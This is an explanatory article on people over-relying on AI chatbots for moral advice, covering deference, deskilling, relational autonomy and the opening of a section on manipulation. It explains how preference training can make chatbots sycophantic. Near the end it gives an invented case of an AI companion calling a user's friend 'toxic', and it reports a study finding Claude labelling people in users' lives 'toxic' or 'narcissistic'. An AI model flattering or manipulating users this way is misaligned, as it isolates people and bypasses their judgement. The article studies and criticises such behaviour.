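# Over-reliance on AI as a Moral Adviser: Dependence, Loss of Moral Autonomy and Manipulation

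## Background: how chatbots became moral advisers

A moral adviser is any person or system that tells someone what is right or wrong for them to do. Parents, friends and clergy have long done this. General chatbots such as ChatGPT now do some of this too, because people ask them about partners, relatives and colleagues as well as for recipes and computer code. Over-reliance means accepting an adviser's answer, or leaving the judgement to it, without good reason. The concern is that a cheap, persuasive AI adviser, available at any hour, could weaken people's moral judgement, make them dependent on it, or steer them for somebody else's benefit.

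An ordinary request shows how these worries differ. A woman cancels dinner at her sister's house an hour beforehand because she is tired. Later she asks a chatbot, "Was I wrong to cancel on my sister?" Within seconds, it replies that she was entitled to rest and that a short apology would be kind.

She might treat the matter as closed and never consider that her sister had spent the afternoon cooking, in which case she has stopped judging for herself. Or she might think carefully about this reply and the next fifty, but become unable to answer a difficult message from her family without asking the chatbot first. The reply might also have been slanted from the start. A company that earns more when users come back has a motive to favour replies that please them, and a reply shaped to please would have cleared her whatever the facts were. Each of these problems can occur without the others.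 One person may defer to a chatbot on a single question and forget about it, another may consult it compulsively but argue with every answer, and a single slanted reply can mislead someone who rarely asks.

An AI "voice" in a person's moral life is mostly a figure of speech for an adviser that is always within reach, but some people do speak with chatbots aloud. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an article in the newsletter Big Technology, put the weekly users of ChatGPT's voice mode at 250 million, including those who only dictate.

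### Reliance, over-reliance, dependence and deference

Reliance is using an adviser's answer, and it is often sensible. If the woman asks for help wording an apology, changes a line and sends it, she has relied on the chatbot without any harm. She over-relies on it if she accepts its verdict that cancelling the dinner was fine, even though she forgot to mention that it was for her sister's birthday. Dependence is a lasting pattern in which a person struggles to decide or cope without the adviser. For example, she may be unable to decide whether to visit her mother until the chatbot replies. Moral deference is believing a moral claim because the adviser said it, without seeing the reasons for it. She defers if the chatbot has made her sure she did nothing wrong but she could not explain why.

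Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make similar distinctions for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They treat over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude that may or may not lead to it. For example, someone in a hurry can rely on a system they hardly trust. They also separate single lapses from what they call overdependence, a pattern of using the system in place of one's own judgement and learning, and note that either can arise without the other. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting sound advice merely because a machine produced it.

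Over-reliance on AI is hard to detect when the question is moral. A doctor who follows a wrong AI diagnosis will usually see evidence of the error, and a programmer can test the code. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that ethical judgements and life choices have no such clear benchmark. An observer can still check whether the user gave the chatbot the relevant facts, or whether she would accept the opposite answer just as readily, but often cannot show that the answer itself is wrong.

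Moral autonomy means forming moral judgements through one's own reflection and values, and acting on them. Moral deskilling means losing the ability to judge moral situations well through lack of practice. Ibrahim and colleagues use the pocket calculator to show that losing a skill does not always matter. People who do less mental arithmetic lose some speed, but calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable, and the capacities that people may hand to them, such as critical reasoning and emotional processing, support many other decisions. These differences give reason to expect harm, but experiments are needed to establish whether moral skill does decline.

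Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than is warranted. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's deliberation, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, so the same product can be a companion to one user and a reference tool to another.

### The first proposals

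Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers as an improvement on unaided human judgement years before ChatGPT existed. The idea grew out of a debate about moral enhancement, the attempt to make people morally better by technical means. Much of that debate concerned drugs and genetic intervention. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, argued that software could help people overcome their psychological limits while leaving them free to disagree about values, because each adviser would work from its user's own values.

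Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their design at length. It has four parts: a monitor that supplies morally relevant information about the surroundings, a prompter that flags morally important situations, an adviser that nudges the user towards a course of action, and an observer that tracks what the user does. Before receiving any advice, the user goes through a list of values, such as legality, fairness, family relationships and keeping promises, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The software then scores every available action on every value, from 1 if the action fully upholds the value to −1 if it fully compromises it, and scales each score by the user's weight. On the simplest reading, the total for an action is a weighted sum:

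total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

Suppose the woman gives promises a weight of 1 and overall benefit a weight of 0.5. Cancelling dinner scores −1 on promises and, because she badly needs the sleep, 0.6 on benefit, for a weighted total of −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. Going has the reverse scores and a total of 0.7, so the software advises her to go. It would advise someone who weights promises at 0.2 and benefit at 1 to cancel, because cancelling would total 0.4 and going −0.4. The design also lets the software adjust the weights to match the user's conduct, so a person who kept cancelling would presumably end up with an adviser that gave promises less weight.

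Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) gave the idea its usual name in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They modelled the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, whose verdicts hold for everyone, the artificial advisor would give conditional verdicts of the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Most of the examples are modest, such as which bin will get a cup recycled, which eggs are really free range, or which restaurant pays its staff properly. In such cases the user already knows what she cares about and lacks only time or information. For people who could not state their principles, the advisor would ask questions and infer them. It could rank several options instead of naming one, and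 a panel of moral experts could help set basic limits, such as ruling out advice to kill or steal.

Giubilini and Savulescu held that such a system would "respect and indeed enhance" moral autonomy, partly because of how users would respond to unwelcome advice. Someone committed to doing the most good might be told that she ought to give away half her income, find this excessive, and either revise her principles or decide to give a third instead. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements reflective equilibrium. Their argument depends on users questioning the advice, since those who simply obey it get none of this benefit.

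Even the early proposals went beyond serving the user's existing values. Giubilini and Savulescu wrote that the advisor would ideally be "a moral adviser and perhaps even persuader". Klincewicz went further and proposed software that argues from moral theories such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. He argued that an adviser bound to its user's values would do little to change a committed racist. He expected his software to succeed where human arguers fail, partly because of the "sometimes undue trust" that people put in automated technologies. His plan relied on this trust, which now worries researchers, to improve people morally. Later critics doubt that deferring to a machine can make anyone morally better.

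### How general chatbots took the role

Developers built today's chatbots to respond on almost any subject, rather than to follow these designs, and users began asking them moral questions. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) reserve the term "artificial moral advisor" for systems explicitly designed to help with ethical decisions, and they describe fully fledged versions as still theoretical. They also raise the possibility that people already use, or misuse, language models for this purpose, and note that OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to give moral advice. Delphi is a research prototype from the Allen Institute that models moral judgements, and Delphi's creators say explicitly that it is not a moral authority.

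Such disclaimers cover only what a developer promises. If the woman asks about her sister and the chatbot gives her a verdict, it is an AI moral adviser whether or not anyone meant it to be. Unlike a user of the planned kind, she never entered any weights. The values behind the reply come mostly from how the developer trained the model, and she cannot inspect them.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. Because the text includes sermons, advice columns and arguments on internet forums, the model can continue a moral question in many styles, but it does not yet answer as one consistent adviser.

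What follows is post-training, the general name for techniques that developers apply after this initial stage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from it. For a chatbot's manner and values, the usual steps are these:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
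2. Human raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version.

A common form of the reward model turns the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A:

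P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The probability is only an estimate of which answer a rater will prefer. If raters tend to prefer an answer that reassures the woman to one that asks what her sister had prepared, the reward model will learn to score reassurance higher, and the next step will make the chatbot more reassuring. This is one way sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it, and it is hard to correct in moral matters because there is no answer key to check the raters' preferences against.

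Many developers also write down principles for the model's behaviour, such as honesty and respect for the user's right to decide. They can have another model grade answers against these principles, or train the chatbot on the document. Outsiders can examine written principles, although a model may follow them unevenly. Finally, a company that builds a product on a finished model can add standing instructions that the user does not normally see. A companion app may use them to give the chatbot a name, a personality and a supposed relationship with the user.

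### How recommendation systems differ

A recommendation system is software that chooses and ranks what a user sees. It usually estimates how likely the user is to click on, finish or share each available video or post, puts the highest-scoring items at the top, and uses the response to improve later estimates. If a user watches a video about demanding relatives, they may see ten more about cutting off one's family. The software rarely states a moral judgment itself. The people who made the videos supply the moral claims, and the software determines which claims the user sees and how often.

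She is therefore unlikely to defer morally to the system itself, because it has given her no claim to believe. The system could still steer her, because what it repeatedly selects can change what seems normal to her or what comes to mind when she next thinks about her sister. This steering is also harder to notice than an answer to a direct question, since she may never have asked for advice.

### The scale of use

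OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026 and passed 1 billion active users that July, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. AI adoption is uneven. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the rate probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

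Most of this use has little to do with morality. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) found that most conversations concern everyday tasks. Only surveys and conversation records can show how many contain moral questions. If one in a hundred weekly users asked for a moral verdict, that would still be 12 million people a week on one company's service. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often, and for a broader range of tasks, over time.

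How companies fund chatbots is relevant to the risk of steering. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after its launch and helps to support the free version. Advertising income gives a company a reason to want frequent visits, but it is not evidence that advertisers influence the chatbot's moral advice.

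### Kinds of evidence

Claims about the risks of over-reliance concern values, cause and effect, and how common the problems are, and no single method can test them all.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | What, if anything, is wrong with leaving moral judgement to a machine? | How often people do so |
| Short experiment | Does a piece of advice change the judgement people give straight afterwards? | Whether the change lasts or affects conduct |
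| Trial over days or weeks | Does repeated use cause dependence or loss of skill? | Effects that take years to appear |
| Audit of a product | How does a chatbot respond to messages that researchers have scripted? | What real users ask, and how they react |
| Survey | Who reports asking for moral advice, and how far do they trust it? | Whether the reports are accurate, and what causes what |
| Conversation records | What do people type, and what do they get back? | What they did next |
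| Case report or lawsuit | What course of events came before a serious harm? | How common it is, and often whether the chatbot caused it |

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and counted an entry as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of such incidents grew as AI spread. They also made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade, so the growth may reflect wider use and more reporting rather than a stronger tendency to over-rely. The count covers every kind of AI system, from medical software to legal research tools, and does not separate out moral advice.

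## Philosophical arguments about deferring to a moral adviser

The complaint that people let others do their moral thinking long predates chatbots. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant lists what people can rely on to avoid thinking for themselves: a book to supply understanding, a pastor to act as their conscience, and a physician to choose their diet. He calls this condition immaturity, meaning the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance, and blames it more on laziness and cowardice than on a lack of intelligence.

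Kant thought that adults ought to judge for themselves. He also thought that people who have always followed guardians become temporarily unable to do so, although they could learn by making a few mistakes. He accused the guardians of encouraging this dependence by making independence look dangerous. Philosophers now discuss these concerns separately, as problems of moral deference, moral deskilling and manipulation.

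Unlike Kant, most modern writers would not criticize someone for letting a physician decide their diet. Few people object to trusting a doctor this way, but many feel uneasy about someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry of deference. They disagree about what explains it, and some deny that it exists.

### An app that is always right

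Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions, such as one about eating steak, the way Google Maps gives directions. Nobody thinks less of a visitor to New York who follows Google Maps. Howell assumes that moral questions have objectively true answers, and he argues that something would seem wrong with simply deferring to Google Morals even if users knew it to be reliable. The usual objections to AI advice, such as error, flattery and commercial slant, do not apply to an app known to be reliable, so anything that still seems wrong must lie in the deference itself.

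For Howell, whether someone has deferred depends on what sustains their belief. If the woman who cancelled dinner at her sister's house sees the reason for the app's answer and would now believe it without the app, she has taken advice, not deferred.

Howell also separates cases by what the user takes from the adviser. The woman might take only a fact, such as how much food a cancelled dinner wastes, and he sees little wrong with that. If she values both honesty and kindness, she might ask which should take priority when her sister wants to know why she really stayed at home. Howell calls this derivative deference, because the answer rests on values she already has, and he finds it more troubling if she does not know which values the adviser is weighing. He considers foundational deference the worst case, in which she asks whether she owes her family anything at all and adopts a value she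 never held.

The early designs for AI moral advisers were meant to support derivative deference, in which the adviser applies the user's own values, and to keep those values visible. With a chatbot, a user cannot easily tell whether it has applied her values or given her new ones.

### Understanding, character and authenticity

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, locates the loss in moral understanding. Her argument has four steps:

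1. A good moral agent needs to grasp why an act is right or wrong, as well as believing truly that it is.
2. This grasp consists of abilities.
3. People develop abilities by practising them, and a bare verdict seldom passes them on.
4. So a person who defers may gain a true belief but still lacks something that a good moral agent needs.

Someone who understands why a moral claim is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do both in similar but not identical cases. If Google Morals tells the woman that she was wrong to cancel, and she understands that this is because the late notice wasted her sister's afternoon of cooking, she can work out that cancelling two days earlier would have been less serious. If she has only the verdict, she will need to ask the app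 about the earlier cancellation as well.

Hills adds an argument about moral worth, which an action has when a person does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change from duty with one who does so from self-interest. Hills considers a third, who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He means well and acts rightly, but in her view his action lacks moral worth because he is responding to another person's word and not to what makes honesty right. Howell disagrees, arguing that someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong may afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong. The priest's testimony explains why the person holds the belief, but it need not be their motive for acting on it.

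Howell also doubts that understanding is what deferrers lack, and tests the idea on invented characters. Urkel has mastered moral theory and can derive and explain any verdict, but he has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app for his starting points, such as whether needless pain is bad. He has understanding as Hills defines it but still seems deficient. Ursula has no theory, explains herself poorly and fails most of the tests for understanding, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, and there is something admirable about her.

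On Howell's account, Ursula has an integrated character. A generous person believes in giving, wants to give, and feels no loss afterwards, and these traits support one another. An app can supply only the belief. The woman using the app might accept that she owes her sister an apology, send one, and still feel only irritation. She would also struggle to see which of her other convictions the new belief contradicts. After a hundred such questions, she could hold a hundred correct verdicts without being able to defend them or apply them to new cases. Howell places the fault in the person, not in the act of deferring, which may still be the best thing she can do.

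Hills replies that intuition carries the same risks. A person can "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much, and a view someone reaches alone can be as isolated as a borrowed one. A true belief taken on trust might also be a first step, with the feelings and connections following later. This part of the dispute is about psychology, specifically whether people who accept a verdict go on to develop those feelings and connections.

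Another objection to moral deference is that a borrowed moral view is inauthentic. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) lists this among the standard objections. People live authentically when their conduct expresses their own values. A view accepted on an adviser's word expresses the adviser's values, so someone who lives by such views is not living by her own values.

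The middle premise is weak. The adviser may have applied the user's own values, and a person may decide after careful thought to trust somebody wiser. On autonomy, Howell similarly argues that someone who freely chooses to defer, and then freely acts on the answer, has not obviously lost any freedom. He also imagines a man with moral amnesia who discovers that he used to think abortion wrong and adopts the view for that reason. The value was authentically his, but readopting it this way seems as odd as taking it from a stranger. If so, a value's origin matters less than whether it connects with what the person now thinks and feels, and the complaint about authenticity becomes part of Howell's argument about character.

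All these arguments apply most directly to an adviser that gives verdicts without reasons, but chatbots usually give reasons too. Landes and colleagues describe a friend who warns against buying an expensive mountain bike because the buyer only wants to ride five flat, paved miles to work. The buyer can see that this is a good reason without trusting the friend's taste in bikes. A chatbot user can likewise judge the chatbot's reasons for herself, and when she does, its reliability hardly matters.

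Landes and colleagues think that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate, because such models produce statistically likely text without any concern for truth. That description leaves out post-training, which steers models toward answers that raters prefer, though those answers are not necessarily true. Even when a reply includes reasons, the user may still be deferring, at least in part. They may skip the reasons, or accept the verdict partly because of them and partly out of trust. Experiments are needed to find out which happens in practice.

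### Asking a better judge

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is an asymmetry between relying on moral testimony and relying on other testimony. She gives everyday examples in which someone asks a friend a moral question and accepts the answer, and nothing seems wrong with doing so. A couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. A journalist leaving for a conflict zone cannot decide whether evading her family's questions would amount to lying. A girl suspects that her friends' pranks on a new classmate have turned into bullying.

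Such people have good reasons to ask for advice. The couple would benefit from one of the answers, and the girl does not want to think badly of her friends. They may know they are biased but not by how much, which makes the bias hard to correct on their own. Other people may also notice more, as an experienced doctor does in an X-ray. Sliwa suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings might be quicker to notice unfairness. She also warns against too much reflection after receiving advice, because reopening the question gives a person another chance to argue away an unwelcome answer.

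Sliwa explains what is disturbing about some cases of moral deference without blaming deference itself. In one case, a man by a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child at the cost of his expensive new suit. His ignorance is alarming, but given that ignorance, he is right to phone. In another, a woman becomes a vegetarian on a friend's word. Her mistake is to rely on one friend's view when thoughtful people disagree about eating meat and another sensible friend would have told her the opposite. In a third, Maria, who has no confidence in herself, leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa agrees that Maria's autonomy is compromised, but locates the problem in her dependence on him, which would be just as troubling if she let him decide what she wore and ate.

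David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly, and that this duty can make deferring to a moral expert admirable or even obligatory. For example, a man dividing his late mother's belongings among his siblings might think that he has a 70% chance of judging fairly and that an old family friend has a 90% chance. By his estimate, following the friend's advice would cut the risk of an unfair division from 30% to 10%. If he insists on deciding alone because it will make him a better person, his siblings bear the added risk for the sake of his moral development.

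The objections about understanding and character concern what deference does to the person who defers, so they carry less weight when a mistake would harm someone else. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She compares them to a person who lacks self-control and should not copy the temperate drinker who stops at one glass of wine. Howell also thinks that people who would otherwise do wrong should often defer. Philosophers still disagree about how many ordinary adults are in that position, and whether they lose anything when they rightly defer.

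These defences assume that the adviser is better placed to judge than the person asking. Sliwa's couple consult a friend because the friend has no stake in the answer. A sycophantic chatbot is, in effect, on the user's side. It has only the account given by the woman who cancelled dinner, and no independent knowledge of her sister. Her bias is a good reason to ask someone else, but an adviser that tends to agree with her is unlikely to correct it.

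She may also find it hard to know how far to trust a chatbot. Howell observes that people accept directions from strangers without asking for a track record, and that they can test a moral adviser on questions they know well before trusting it on others. This test works with a friend, because someone who handles easy cases well probably understands something that also applies to hard ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects that inference for language models, arguing that good answers in moral scenarios do not show the understanding or concern that normally lies behind moral judgement. A model might still be reliable without understanding anything, as a calculator is, but the woman would then need evidence that it is reliable on her kind of question. Such evidence is hard to get without known correct answers to check the model's answers against.

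### Moral deskilling as a causal claim

Repeated deference may change a person even if a single act of deference does no harm. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, took the idea of deskilling from sociologists who studied how automation devalued the know-how of machinists and other trained workers. She argued that moral skills might be vulnerable too, using examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. Pak-Hang Wong, in *Rituals and Machines* (2019), explains Vallor's example of robot caregivers. Nurses learn how to comfort frightened patients by looking after them, so if robots take over that work, new nurses may never learn it. Vallor would still use robots for tasks that overburden nurses, so that nurses have more time to care for patients.

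The same reasoning about moral advisers makes a prediction about cause and effect:

1. People acquire and keep good moral judgement through practice and feedback.
2. Consulting an AI adviser reduces the practice, the feedback or both.
3. Nothing else in the user's life makes up for the reduction.
4. So the user's moral judgement becomes worse than it would otherwise have been.

The conclusion is about how users judge compared with how they would have judged without the adviser, so a test needs a comparison group as well as measurements before and after they use it. Each premise could also turn out to be false. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for an Australian National University research project led by Seth Lazar and Claire Benn, considers whether people can acquire skill in moral judgement purely by study. The team expects to find that they cannot, because people are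 unlikely to become sensitive to the morally relevant features of a situation without experience.

The second premise fails for anyone who would otherwise not have thought about the matter. The woman may reflect more on her sister's feelings with a chatbot than she would have alone. Researchers could check this by comparing how long people deliberate, and how many relevant considerations they raise, with and without an adviser. On the third premise, Vallor herself expects that technology could improve some moral skills, which she calls upskilling, although in 2015 she saw no market or cultural forces encouraging this. The Australian National University team give the example of a household robot that shops and cooks, leaving parents more time for their children.

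To test the causal claim, the team suggest having participants make moral decisions alone, make them with a machine, or leave them to the machine, and then giving participants an opportunity to cheat. This could reveal a brief drop in moral effort. But cheating reflects conduct more than judgement, and an hour in a laboratory is too short to weaken a skill that took twenty years to build. Trials in which people use an adviser for weeks would test the claim better.

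The team describe a second way that deskilling can happen. People tend to defer to automated systems, many of which give verdicts without explaining them. If a machine decided court cases without giving reasons, lawyers would learn to predict its decisions and would get worse at arguing about the law. This objection applies less to a chatbot that explains its answers, provided that users read the explanations.

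Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of technology, fears a further outcome he calls "no-skilling", in which people never acquire moral judgement. Researchers who looked only for a decline in moral judgement could miss this, because people who never acquired it would show no decline.

Losing a skill may not matter. The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, would not call it deskilling when pocket calculators replaced long division by hand, because the need for the skill disappeared along with the ability. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah recalls that bards once memorized whole epics, and that writing made this unnecessary. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that the only skills people should avoid losing are certain fundamental ones. On this view, relying on a robot vacuum cleaner is fine, but relying on a language model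 to choose whom to date seems problematic.

There are good reasons to count moral judgement as a fundamental skill. The Australian National University team point out that automated systems often fail in unusual cases, and that people learn to handle these by dealing with simple ones first. Because AI systems learn from past data, they also tend to reproduce past values, so people need enough skill to notice when those values should change. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) appeals instead to a duty to develop one's own faculties, which it finds in Aristotle, Kant, John Stuart Mill and Motsamai Molefe. If there is such a duty, losing the skill would matter even if the AI never failed.

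The comparison with calculators also fails because a moral adviser requires more of its user. Someone doing long division only has to copy the numbers correctly, but someone who wants moral advice must first notice that there is a moral question and then decide which facts to mention. Howell remarks that even a man who looks up every moral question would need a sophisticated moral sensibility to recognise one. If it never occurs to the woman that her sister spent the afternoon cooking, she will leave it out, and even the best adviser will judge the case without that fact unless it asks.

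Some critics accept the danger but think that Vallor's account puts too much on the individual. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Sigurd Hovd points to institutional structures as a source of ethical deskilling in the military. Wong objects that a theory centred on personal practice can lead to blaming users for choosing the wrong technology, as if they always chose freely and knew best. He turns to Confucian ethics, in which relationships and social roles partly make people who they are. On this view, people learn virtue by taking part in shared customs, or rituals, where others can see and judge how well they do.

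### Depending on other people

Feminist philosophers have made a related case against the ideal of complete self-sufficiency. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar gathered much of this work in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On relational accounts, people become able to govern their own lives through their relationships with others, and often need continuing support to do so. A child learns to weigh reasons by arguing with parents and friends. An adult who talks through a hard decision with her brother is exercising her autonomy, and may exercise it better than someone who decides alone. Dependence is normal on this view, and a relationship threatens autonomy when it weakens a person's trust in her own judgement.

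Andrea Westlund, who works in this tradition, argues that an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. The woman could take a friend's advice about the dinner and still pass this test, as long as she can respond when her sister objects. Sliwa's Maria fails it if all she can say is that her husband decided. A chatbot user can pass too, but only if she can answer her sister without consulting her phone.

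If relying on others for moral advice is normal, critics of AI advisers have to explain why a chatbot is worse than a friend, a priest or a book. One difference is that a chatbot answers immediately, at any hour and as often as it is asked. A friend may be asleep, so the person has to wait and may think the problem through in the meantime. A friend also gets tired of repeated messages about the same quarrel, which limits dependence. But constant availability is also the chatbot's main benefit for someone who has nobody else to ask.

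Friends and chatbots also differ in how they convey confidence. A friend may hesitate, or admit to never having liked the sister, which helps the user judge how much weight to give the advice. A chatbot can answer easy and contested questions in equally fluent prose. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* notes that moral claims tend to feel like facts, so advice full of moral justification can seem especially compelling. However, *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on language models and online advice, describes validation and hedging as the models' default manner. A reply can be vague about who was at fault and still leave the user sure that she was right to feel as she did.

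In Plato's telling, as Appiah recounts, Socrates complained that written words give everyone the same reply and cannot answer questions. This complaint largely doesn't apply to a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions and fit its advice to what the user has told it about her family. But a chatbot may also change its advice because the user is disappointed, whereas the advice in a book stays the same.

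Finally, a chatbot is not part of the user's life or community. Scientific American points out that it has no lived experience, and that people who seek moral advice often want closeness more than instruction. A friend who gives advice may later meet the people it affected, and may have to admit that it was bad. A priest speaks for a tradition whose other members can recognise the teaching or dispute it. *Recognition Without Authorization* holds that a chatbot's advice, blended from so many sources, lacks the force that any particular community would recognise as adequate. Some users will welcome that distance, because a person whose family or congregation condemns them may badly need an outside view.

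### One adviser for millions

Friends and priests advise a few people each, whereas one chatbot may advise millions. This could matter even if the chatbot's advice is no worse than a friend's. Suppose 1,000 people face the same moral question and each asks a different friend, who has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. On average 100 people get bad advice, and the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose they all ask one adviser that also has a 10% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer. The average is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. With separate friends, about 900 people get good advice and are in a position to object to the bad advice, but nobody is when the single adviser is wrong.

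Some philosophers think something would be missing even if the shared adviser were always right. Gregory Kaebnick, in *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?*, compares moral rules to laws in a democracy. He argues that the people who live under the rules must endorse them, and that endorsement means little unless they think about the rules and settle them together. Iskra Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, finds the main accounts of the individual deferrer's failings inadequate and likewise bases a moderate distrust of moral testimony on collective governance. If everybody used Google Morals, they would all have true moral beliefs that none of them had helped to work out. How much would be lost depends on whether people discover moral truths or partly make them. Howell's thought experiment assumes that people discover them, so it cannot settle the question.

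Real chatbots may produce less uniformity than this argument implies. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that different models often disagree about everyday dilemmas. A single model can also give contradictory moral advice when users word the question differently. Sycophancy makes verdicts less uniform too. The woman and her sister could each describe the cancelled dinner to the same chatbot and each hear that she had behaved reasonably. They would then hold opposite views more confidently than before. Millions of users may share a cautious, validating style of advice more than a set of moral opinions, and the paper traces that style in part to training on human ratings.

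A provider could still choose to give its model a definite moral outlook. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether such a model can change users' moral inclinations for weeks. If it can, one company's decision could change the moral views of a whole population. The Australian National University team recommend having many different AI systems, making it easier for new companies to build them, and leaving enough morally important decisions to people. Someone who only ever consults one chatbot would gain little from this variety, but she would at least meet people who had received different advice.

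### The Socratic assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers tried to keep the benefits of an AI adviser without having users defer to it. They rejected machines that would make moral decisions for people. They were also dissatisfied with advisers that apply the user's stated values, since users of such a system need not examine those values. Their assistant would hold a Socratic conversation with the user, supplying facts, asking what she means by her terms, pointing out gaps in her logic, testing whether her judgement is plausible, and reminding her of her limitations. She would make the decision herself, and the assistant could help her carry it out.

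In the case of the cancelled dinner, such an assistant would question the woman instead of giving a verdict. It might ask what the sister had already done by the time the message arrived, and whether the woman would have minded such short notice herself. By answering, she practises the abilities on Hills's list and reaches a conclusion that connects with her other beliefs. This also partly answers Vallor's worry, because the adviser provides practice instead of replacing it. Landes and colleagues, who regard weighing an adviser's reasons as far better than deferring, list Socratic dialogue as one thing an artificial moral adviser might do.

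But questions can steer people too. The woman will probably feel guilty if the assistant asks how hard the sister had worked, and excused if it asks how exhausted she was herself. She may notice this influence less than an open verdict, because the conclusion feels like her own. The assistant also cannot be entirely neutral. If it tests only for consistency, it will help a consistent racist become more articulate. If it treats some conclusions as implausible, it is applying its own moral standards, which somebody had to choose.

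As a partial remedy, Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels (2023) proposed using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of wisdom, so that the questions do not all come from one outlook. The user would have to judge between them, which would give her more practice but take longer. Many people who ask a chatbot for advice want an answer, which they can get from another product.

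A Socratic assistant would also need to reason well about morality, not just avoid offensive replies. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) therefore evaluates language models as moral assistants. Even a capable questioner might leave users dependent in a new way, unable to think a problem through without its prompts. Detecting this would require testing how they judge without the assistant.

Sliwa's and Enoch's arguments also count against an assistant that always prompts users to reflect instead of answering them. Reflection gives a biased person more chances to talk herself into the answer she wants, and someone else may be in danger while she reflects. If a man sees a child drowning in a lake and phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit, a good friend tells him to save the child. An assistant could answer directly in urgent cases and ask questions in the rest, but it would then be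 making a moral judgement for the user about which cases are urgent.

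## When a trusted adviser's influence becomes manipulation

An adviser can steer its user just by asking questions, so manipulation must involve more than influence. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses Robert Noggle's survey of the main proposals. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal messages do this, and guilt trips may too. Others see it as pressure too weak to count as coercion, and still others as trickery, as when Iago stokes Othello's jealousy.

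### A friend called "toxic"

In an invented case, a woman who cancelled dinner at her sister's house has told her AI companion over several months that she is afraid of being judged. A friend says that she should apologise to her sister and spend less time on the app. When she tells the companion about this, it replies that the friend sounds toxic and that the woman deserves people who accept her as she is. She stops answering the friend's messages.

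*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In some, Claude labelled people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about those relationships, without helping them work out what they valued.

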